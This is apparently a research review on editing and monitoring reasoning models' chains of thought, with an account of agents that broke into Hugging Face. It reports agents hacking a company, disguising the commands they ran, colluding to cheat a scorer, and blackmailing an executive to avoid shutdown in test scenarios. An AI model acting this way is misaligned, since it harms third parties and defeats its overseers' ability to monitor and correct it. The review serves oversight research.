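Ordinary instruction-tuned models seem to have trouble both noticing and fixing errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four such models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. Even when told where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. Inserting an expression of uncertainty steered them away from wrong paths, so the paper proposes having an outside monitor find the error and insert such text to prompt a correction.

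### Adding guidance to the reasoning

An operator can also edit the reasoning to remind a model of something it might overlook. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) inserts a short first-person sentence into the reasoning. If a user asks for a travel plan without commas, the inserted sentence might be "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." The method needs no training, and a simple program can insert the text when the model starts to reason, when it writes a word such as "wait", or when it is about to finish.

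The researchers tested the inserted sentence on 500 prompts containing rules that a program could check. Compared with the unchanged prompt, it raised the share of answers that followed every rule by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points across four models. For R1-Qwen-32B, the gain was 6.7 points over the unchanged prompt but only 1.9 over a prompt that repeated the rules as a reminder. Most of that model's improvement could therefore have come from repeating the rules, regardless of where they were repeated.

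A second test measured whether a model followed its main instruction when the text it had to process contained an unrelated one. An agent needs this ability when it reads web pages or emails containing such instructions. The table shows how often the model ignored the unrelated instruction.

| Model | Plain prompt | Plain prompt and inserted thought | Prompt with reminder | Reminder and inserted thought |
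|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 50.2% | 46.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 31.4% | 36.2% | 43.4% |

Adding the thought helped every model with either prompt, and performance on the main task changed by less than one point. The thought alone did better than the reminder alone on two models, tied on one and did worse on QwQ-32B. The results are good evidence for using both, but weaker evidence that guidance works better in the reasoning than in the prompt.

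Inserting the sentence at the start of the reasoning worked best. This fits von Recum and colleagues' finding that early mistakes do the most damage, since early text can affect everything that follows. The researchers also report that a model attends mainly to its own reasoning while it reasons and less to the prompt, which may explain why a reminder placed in the reasoning helps.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Steer Reasoning Direction by Thinking Intervention?*, varied the position and style of the inserted text on questions that require a model to combine several facts. Their method improved results by an average of 9.4% on R1-series models but only 1.9% on Qwen3 models. A method that works well on one model family may therefore help another much less.

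Inserted guidance can also make a model safer. In the Thinking Intervention experiments, it raised the refusal rate for unsafe requests by up to 40 points on one benchmark. Edits to a model's reasoning can also make it less safe.

### Writing a new thought or resampling one

Experiments disagree about whether an operator does better to write a new thought herself or to resample one.

Macar and colleagues tested both methods on four reasoning models in a fictional office. The model manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. The researchers collected 20 reasoning chains from each model that ended in blackmail. They inserted sentences that might deter the blackmail, for example by expressing doubt, considering ethics or suggesting alternatives. They did the same in a whistleblowing scenario.

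Some of these sentences were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different context. All three kinds had small and unstable effects on the final decision. The researchers also sampled new sentences from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing.

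Informal experiments published in 2026 had nearly the opposite result. They also used DeepSeek-R1 and a blackmail scenario, along with two other models and four other settings. Inserting text at random positions usually steered the models best, while resampling had little effect in any setting. Inserting text also helped when the prompt already contained carefully chosen guidance.

| | Macar and colleagues | Later informal experiments |
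|---|---|---|
| Models | Four, including DeepSeek-R1 | Three, including DeepSeek-R1 |
| Tasks | Blackmail and whistleblowing | Blackmail and four others |
| Inserted text | Sentences at influential positions | Prepared text repeated at random positions |
| Resampling | Keep a sentence that has the wanted meaning | Regenerate until listed words are absent |
| More effective method | Resampling | Insertion |

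Differences between the models or tasks probably don't explain the disagreement, because both groups tested DeepSeek-R1 in blackmail scenarios. They may have used different versions of the model and scenario, but their methods differed much more.

In the later experiments, resampling only removed words such as "leverage" and "pressure", rather than selecting continuations that express a particular idea. Suppose 60% of a model's possible continuations use one of those words, 35% move toward blackmail in other words, and 5% express doubt. Rejecting every continuation that uses a listed word raises the share expressing doubt to only 5/40, or 12.5%. Keeping only the continuations that express doubt, which also counts as resampling, raises it to 100%.

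Details of the later experiments support this explanation. Most removals took only one or two attempts, so the listed words were easy to avoid, yet the model's behaviour hardly changed. The researchers also examined 30 failures of a related method that replaced listed phrases with prepared text. In 83% of them, the model had expressed the unwanted idea in words that weren't on the list. EditAct's resampling, which didn't select for meaning either, had also helped little.

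This explains the weak results of resampling but not the strong results of inserted text, which may be due to repetition. The later experiments inserted the text about once in every tenth of the reasoning, so a model that returned to its old plan soon received the same guidance again.

Macar and colleagues' inserted sentences often had a brief effect too. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan in the nearby text 64.7% of the time, almost as often as resampled ones (67.4%). The model ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. These differences seem too small to explain the large gap in final decisions. A likely reason for the gap is that models followed many of the handwritten sentences briefly before reverting. Macar and colleagues report that models often ignored such sentences or quickly overwrote them.

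The sentences differed in more than their origin. A resampled sentence about alternatives may mention a particular colleague the model could email, while a handwritten one may be more general. This extra detail may explain some of the advantage of resampling, and an operator could include it in her own sentence.

Settling the question would require testing both kinds of resampling, and both single and repeated insertions, on the same model and scenario. Until then, an operator who wants to change an agent's behavior has some reason to write the guidance herself and repeat it. A researcher who wants to know which thought caused a decision has more reason to resample for meaning, because the new text stays close to what the model would naturally write. But this takes a lot of compute. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence to measure its importance, and they consider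 their approach more suitable for analysis afterwards than for live monitoring.

Their measurements also show that the most alarming sentence may be the wrong one to edit. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared for good after one to four removals, but removing them had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. An operator who deleted only the remarks about survival would make the reasoning look better without changing the outcome much.

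### Answers that depart from the edited reasoning

Even if the edit still affects the conclusion of the reasoning, the final answer may not reflect it. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, the inserted error 3 + 4 = 6 led the model to conclude in its reasoning that the answer was $20. It then gave the correct answer, $18, without mentioning the mistake.

On the school word problems, the three R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning and then gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases. On harder mathematics problems, they did so in 41% to 59%. The rates for Qwen3-4B were lower, at 20.1% and 10.8%, because it more often corrected the error openly.

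A model might have memorised the answers or solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues found the same pattern on new, unpublished problems, which makes memorisation unlikely. The pattern also persisted when they hid the question from the model or made it begin its answer with "Based on my thinking above". These checks make it less likely that the model solved the problem again, but they may not rule it out, because reasoning about a word problem often repeats the numbers in the question and the model could have used those.

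Models rarely corrected their own mistakes this way. R1-8B reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the unedited word problems and still gave the right answer in about one in nine of those cases (1.9% of all problems). The other three models recovered from 5% to 9% of their wrong chains.

Phan and colleagues infer that models seldom use their ability to criticise themselves unless someone inserts an error. But a model's own errors occur on problems it finds hard, while the inserted errors were spread across all the problems, most of which the model could solve. This difference in difficulty could explain much of the gap between how models handle the two kinds of error. A better comparison would insert a model's typical errors into problems it normally solves.

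Operators want a silent correction only when their edit is wrong, and they can't tell from the reasoning whether one will happen. In 17% of the 30 failures in the later steering experiments, the reasoning followed the edits throughout but the final response didn't. Experimenters should therefore measure an edit's effect on the answer or action as well as on the text that leads to it.

Reasoning can also carry the influence of information that does not appear in it, as in Bürger and colleagues' medical cases. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They chose 40 reasoning chains in which the model reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue.

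The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused it. The hint had biased many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. An operator who removes misleading information from an agent's instructions halfway through a task may therefore also need to discard the reasoning the agent has already written.

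### Models that recognise inserted text

A model might also treat an edit differently because it recognises that someone else wrote the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using harmless preferences such as indie games versus blockbusters. They kept only questions that the model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice, either as reasoning, as the start of an answer, or as an earlier turn in the conversation.

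They measured detection, which was whether the model identified the inserted text as not its own when asked afterwards, and resistance, which was whether it abandoned the position in that text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 35% of the altered reasoning, resisted 49% of it, and never flagged unaltered text.

Across all the models and types of edit, detection and resistance had almost no correlation (r = 0.08). In 25% of cases with altered reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference but claimed the altered text as its own. In another 11%, it recognised the text as foreign but followed it anyway. If a model doesn't object to an edit, an operator therefore can't conclude that it accepted the edit, nor can she assume that it will reject any edit it recognises.

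A mismatch with the model's style mainly affected whether it detected the edit, while a mismatch with its preferences mainly affected whether it resisted. Imitating the model's style may therefore make an edit less noticeable without making it much more persuasive. Resampled text should match the model's style better, but the model may still resist it if it argues against something the model consistently prefers.

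Detection also depends on the prompt. With stronger prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the altered reasoning. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the prompt gave a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of the model's response, and listed signs to look for. Such tests measure how well a model can detect edits when it is looking for them, not how often it notices them during ordinary work. Earlier tests by Africa, Souly and colleagues in *Prefill awareness* found that the ability varied between models and rarely appeared spontaneously in normal conversation.

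Wang and colleagues put altered imitation reasoning at the start of Claude Opus 4.5's visible response, because developers of closed models may not let outsiders insert text into the actual reasoning. A model might be better or worse at recognising changes to its real reasoning.

Results from longer agent tasks are harder to interpret. In 88% of cases where earlier turns showed egregiously misaligned actions, Claude Opus 4.5 said it hadn't written those turns. It may have recognised that the text wasn't its own, or disowned behaviour it was trained to avoid. Wang and colleagues had no examples of the model misbehaving on its own to use as a control.

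On programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim work as their own when it had succeeded than when it had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. In some records, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited these as signs that the text wasn't its own. Removing the tags substantially changed the results. A researcher who edits an agent's history should check what the software adds to it, or the agent may respond to a stray tag instead of the edited thought.

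### Working on activations instead of words

If a model reverts to its earlier plan or ignores an edit, an operator with access to its activations can try to change those instead. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) combines the two approaches by editing a written description of the activations. One model translates an activation into a short explanation, and another turns an explanation back into an activation. The goal was to stop Qwen3-1.7B from repeatedly checking correct work.

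Vitenko chose 35 places in a single reasoning chain where the model was about to express doubt. The last paragraph of each explanation predicted what the model would write next. He replaced that paragraph with a prediction that the model would continue the solution. If e is the original explanation, e′ is the edited one and R turns text into an activation, the change is

δ = R(e′) − R(e)

He scaled the 35 changes to the same length and averaged them into one direction, N. In later runs, after a short initial delay, he added α‖h‖N to the activation h at the end of each paragraph. With the strength α set to 1, the added vector is as long as the activation itself, so the intervention is forceful.

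On 1,319 school word problems, the method cut text by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On harder mathematics problems, it cut text by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. The direction also worked on larger Qwen3 models after a further mapping step, but it lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 points at every model size.

The method removes useful checks along with useless ones. In the chain that supplied the 35 places, for example, the model had calculated an area of 624 although the problem gave it as 288, and its doubt exposed the mistake. Vitenko trained a classifier that predicted fairly well when a useful check was about to begin, but two attempts to make the method more selective didn't improve the trade-off between accuracy and length.

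It is also unclear how much the meaning of the edited explanation matters. Subtracting the direction made the model express doubt more often, as one would expect. But when Vitenko edited the explanations to predict doubt, adding the resulting direction didn't. He also didn't test whether generic text would work as well as explanations of the model's own activations. So the experiment shows that edited text can yield a useful direction, but not that an operator can produce a specific change by describing it in the text.

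Activations can also contain information about mistakes that isn't in the written reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether its reasoning was correct. The classifier scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only surface features of the text scored 0.59. The models' stated confidence was almost as high for wrong reasoning (4.55 out of 5) as for correct reasoning (4.87).

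Yuan and colleagues couldn't use this signal to fix the errors and concluded that it reflects how well the reasoning is going but doesn't control it. Phan and colleagues had more success with a different signal. They compared activations from answers in which a model silently recovered from an inserted error with activations from ordinary correct answers. Adding the difference made models better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. The two results are compatible because a signal can indicate an error without being part of the process that corrects it.

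Zavattari and colleagues' agents showed a similar gap between belief and action. Four of the five model families asked needless questions even though they represented the request correctly. In the fifth, Phi-4, needless questions coincided with a mistaken representation of the request. Improving the model's understanding of the request might therefore help Phi-4, but the other four already understand it.

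They used this difference to decide when to intervene. Their program changed the activations only if one classifier classified the request as clear and another predicted that the agent was about to ask about it. This removed most of the simulated supervisor's workload and preserved the questions the agent had good reason to ask.

These agents wrote no reasoning, so the result applies to thought edits only by analogy. But it fits Mouseli and Moayedi's finding that correcting the stated facts in a chain of reasoning rarely changed the action when the recommendation stayed the same. If an agent writes that only one draft is addressed to Sam but then plans to ask which draft the user means, the operator should edit the planned question and leave the belief alone.

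Zavattari and colleagues first planned to study a different fault. In 45% to 67% of cases, agents based on three models repeated a question that the user had already answered. The repetition disappeared when the software gave the agent its own earlier question as part of the input, although it had looked like a problem inside the models.

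## Who can read and change the reasoning of deployed systems

Most researchers who edited a model's reasoning could run the model themselves. Companies that build agents on Claude, GPT or Gemini usually reach the model through an API, an interface that sends text to the developer's servers and returns the model's output. They can edit the model's reasoning only if the API accepts the edit.

### What the closed models return

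Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not give API customers the raw reasoning of their current leading models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, says that a separate model summarises Claude's reasoning and that Claude never receives the summary. OpenAI provides summaries only on request, and Google Cloud makes them optional for Gemini.

Earlier models returned more of their reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. Since Claude Opus 4.7, new models have returned no readable reasoning by default.

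A summary may also leave out doubts that an operator needs to know about, and so make an agent look surer than it is. When von Recum and colleagues had reasoning paraphrased, many of its expressions of doubt disappeared.

An agent that uses tools needs its earlier reasoning when a tool result comes back, so the customer's software has to return that reasoning to the model. Developers encrypt the reasoning so that customers can return it without reading it. Each block of Claude's reasoning comes with a signature that contains an encrypted copy of the full text. Anthropic's server decrypts the copy and puts the original text into the model's input. The server ignores anything the operator types into the empty field where a summary would go. Google's *Thought signatures* tells customers to return Gemini's encrypted reasoning unchanged.

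With encryption alone, a customer could still make one kind of thought edit by keeping a block of reasoning, unread, and changing the conversation before it. Mouseli and Moayedi's swap similarly paired one conversation history with the reasoning from another. The newest models block this too.

| Developer | Readable reasoning | Reasoning sent back to the model | If an earlier message has changed |
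|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summary, off by default on newer models | Encrypted, must be unchanged | Error, or the later reasoning is dropped |
| OpenAI | Summary on request | Encrypted | Later reasoning dropped, from GPT-6.2 on |
| Google Cloud | Optional summary | Encrypted, must be unchanged | Mismatched reasoning left out |

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the restriction is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's output without permission. A user could get Claude to print the reasoning inside an encrypted block by editing the conversation before it. Anthropic also wants to stop people from replaying reasoning under different, possibly hostile instructions. The restriction covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models, it covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026.

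Customers could once also write the beginning of Claude's reply and have the model continue it. Wang and colleagues used this to put imitation reasoning at the start of Claude Opus 4.5's visible response. Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic has rejected such requests, so outside researchers can't repeat that experiment on newer Claude models. It is less clear whether OpenAI and Google allow them. OpenAI lets customers send back earlier messages under the model's name, including short progress notes, but in its example these messages are complete and the model then writes a new one.

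### What a customer can still delete

Customers can still remove reasoning, although they can't read it. On Claude models with the new restriction, they can delete blocks from the start of a conversation, but deleting one from the middle invalidates all the later ones. They can also replace the whole session with a summary and let the model start its reasoning over. OpenAI allows customers to delete whole items from the history, as long as they don't edit the rest.

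The new restriction can even help an operator who wants to remove misleading information. Macar and colleagues found that a misleading hint kept influencing the model after the hint was removed, through reasoning the model had already written. If an operator removes such a hint from a conversation with Claude Fable 5.2 and chooses to drop the affected blocks, all the reasoning after the hint is removed too. This discards sound reasoning along with the biased reasoning, however, and Anthropic warns that the model may then produce much more output.

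### Models with open weights

People who run an open-weight model themselves can make any of the edits that von Recum and colleagues tested. They can stop the model after any word, change what it has written and let it continue. OpenAI's gpt-oss is one such model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends a format that returns the raw reasoning unless the request excludes it. OpenAI says its hosted models will not return raw reasoning for the time being.

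An operator who runs an open model has to check that the chat template passes the edited reasoning back to the model. She also has to protect that text from outsiders. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, renaming objects in a robot policy's reasoning lowered its success rate by about 20 points. Where closed models encrypt their reasoning, altered text doesn't reach the model. This guards against tampering but also blocks an operator's corrections.

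### Adding guidance during a run

The main alternative in commercial products is to send the agent a message while it works. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT* describes an early version, an "Update" button that lets users add context while GPT-5 Pro or Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks, is running.

OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes a similar feature for companies that build on the GPT-6 models. In its example, a user asks for a project plan for an app and then adds, while the model is working, that one developer must be able to finish the app in two weeks. The server finishes the current piece of output and any tool work it is already running itself, then starts a new response that accounts for the message. If the agent is waiting for a result from the customer's software, the server holds the message until the result arrives. The feature doesn't rewrite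 output the customer has already received or undo earlier actions.

Unlike a thought edit, a message leaves the old reasoning in place. Many recent models carry their earlier reasoning forward by default, so the agent's input may contain both the correction and its own mistaken belief.

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a hint from a second model helped much less than replacing the agent's reasoning and action. But a message from the user may influence an agent more than such a hint.

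Anthropic lets the customer's software add a system message partway through a conversation, such as a notice that the workspace is now read-only. Claude gives this message the same authority as the instructions at the start, which should help when it conflicts with the agent's plan. A reminder can also apply to a single step, in which case the software adds a fresh copy after each set of tool results. Repeated insertions also worked well in the later blackmail experiments, but those went inside the reasoning rather than between stretches of it.

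The operator has to know what the agent is doing to send it a useful message. Some Claude models write a progress update before using a tool, describing what they have just found and what they will do next. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model writes that a program never renews an expired login token and names the file it will edit. An operator who knows the fault is elsewhere could then step in.

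An operator can't correct the agent by rewriting its update, because the server restores the model's original version. The model can also skip updates. It writes fewer at higher effort settings and in long series of tool calls, which is probably when an operator most needs them.

A written plan is easier to change. In AgentClick, for example, the agent waits while the user edits its plan. The edit gives the agent new text to follow, but the hidden reasoning behind the old plan can remain in its input. Anthropic's restriction wouldn't remove that reasoning, because it affects only blocks after the edit. The operator might therefore want to state in the plan why she changed it, since a new action helped Sun and colleagues' agent more when it came with new reasoning.

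### Reading the reasoning behind the Hugging Face attack

A closed model's developer and the outsiders it invites can still read the model's raw reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done and why.

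Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Judging by their reasoning, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An observer who saw only the break-in might have guessed that they wanted the answers to the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the test expected. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers improperly. In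 a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists finding solutions to particular tasks and gaining shared resources among the less common motives.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. An operator who read the agents' reasoning in time could have corrected this false belief. That might have removed the main reason for the attack, but the agents would probably have gone on to cheat on the test. The correction might not have lasted, because hundreds of other agents were repeating the belief on the message board.

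A reminder of the rules might not have helped much, since the agents already recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack began soon took part.

The reasoning was sometimes a better record than the log of actions. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had made it look as though they had run a different command from the one they ran. After one such test, the agent noted with excitement in its next thought that the trick had worked. The investigators found only small cases that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

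The investigators also couldn't test whether the agents' stated motive had caused the behaviour, because about 95% of the agents were instances of an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated. They would have needed to change the agents' belief about the scorer and see whether the agents still attacked. Reasoning can also leave out things that influence a decision, as Bürger and colleagues showed with medical cases.

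The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so their account of the agents' motives may be too charitable. They saw no sign that it lied, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

Readers outside OpenAI have less information. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. Some of the others appear only in paraphrase. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

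### What could make the reasoning less useful

Even people with full access could no longer diagnose and correct agents this way if the agents stopped reasoning in text. A model that passed activations instead of words from one step to the next would not need text as its working memory. An operator would then have to edit the activations directly, which has so far been less precise in experiments such as Vitenko's.

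This could also happen gradually, without a new design, as Korbak and colleagues warn. Among robot policies, ERVLA already acts without writing any reasoning.

Training can also make the reasoning misleading. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader reads the reasoning and penalises any mention of cheating, the agent can score better by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. If the grader can't detect cheating any other way, it rewards both equally.

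Keeping the reasoning away from the grader can reduce this risk. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. They suggest this may be one reason the agents tried to falsify their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning. They aren't sure, and the agents may have picked up the idea from a paper about the test. Under this policy, however, the grader will miss cheating that an agent discusses openly in its reasoning.

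Rewarding agreement between reasoning and action, as in Foutter and colleagues' driving experiments, can also change what the policy writes. The policy could learn to act on its explanation, as an operator would want, or to write an explanation that fits the path it would have taken anyway.

A company that showed the public all of its model's raw reasoning would have a commercial reason to train the model to write thoughts that look good. Showing customers only summaries may reduce that pressure. The company can then leave the original text alone, and its own staff may learn more from it.

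Reasoning can also become hard to read even when nothing is hidden. One agent in the Hugging Face incident wrote, "Could strategically manipulate trajectory evidence? Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript." The last two words could mean either that the transcript includes the agent's thoughts or that it records only its actions. Wijk and colleagues found such passages difficult to interpret without a lot of context, and in a few cases were still unsure what the agent had meant. Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

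These passages show why reasoning like this is hard to edit. An operator has to understand a note before she can tell whether it is wrong, and a full English sentence from her would stand out among the agent's clipped notes. She might do better to resample the note until the agent writes a suitable one, but she would still have to understand each version to choose between them. The passages come from only two models, so they don't show that reasoning in general is becoming harder to read.
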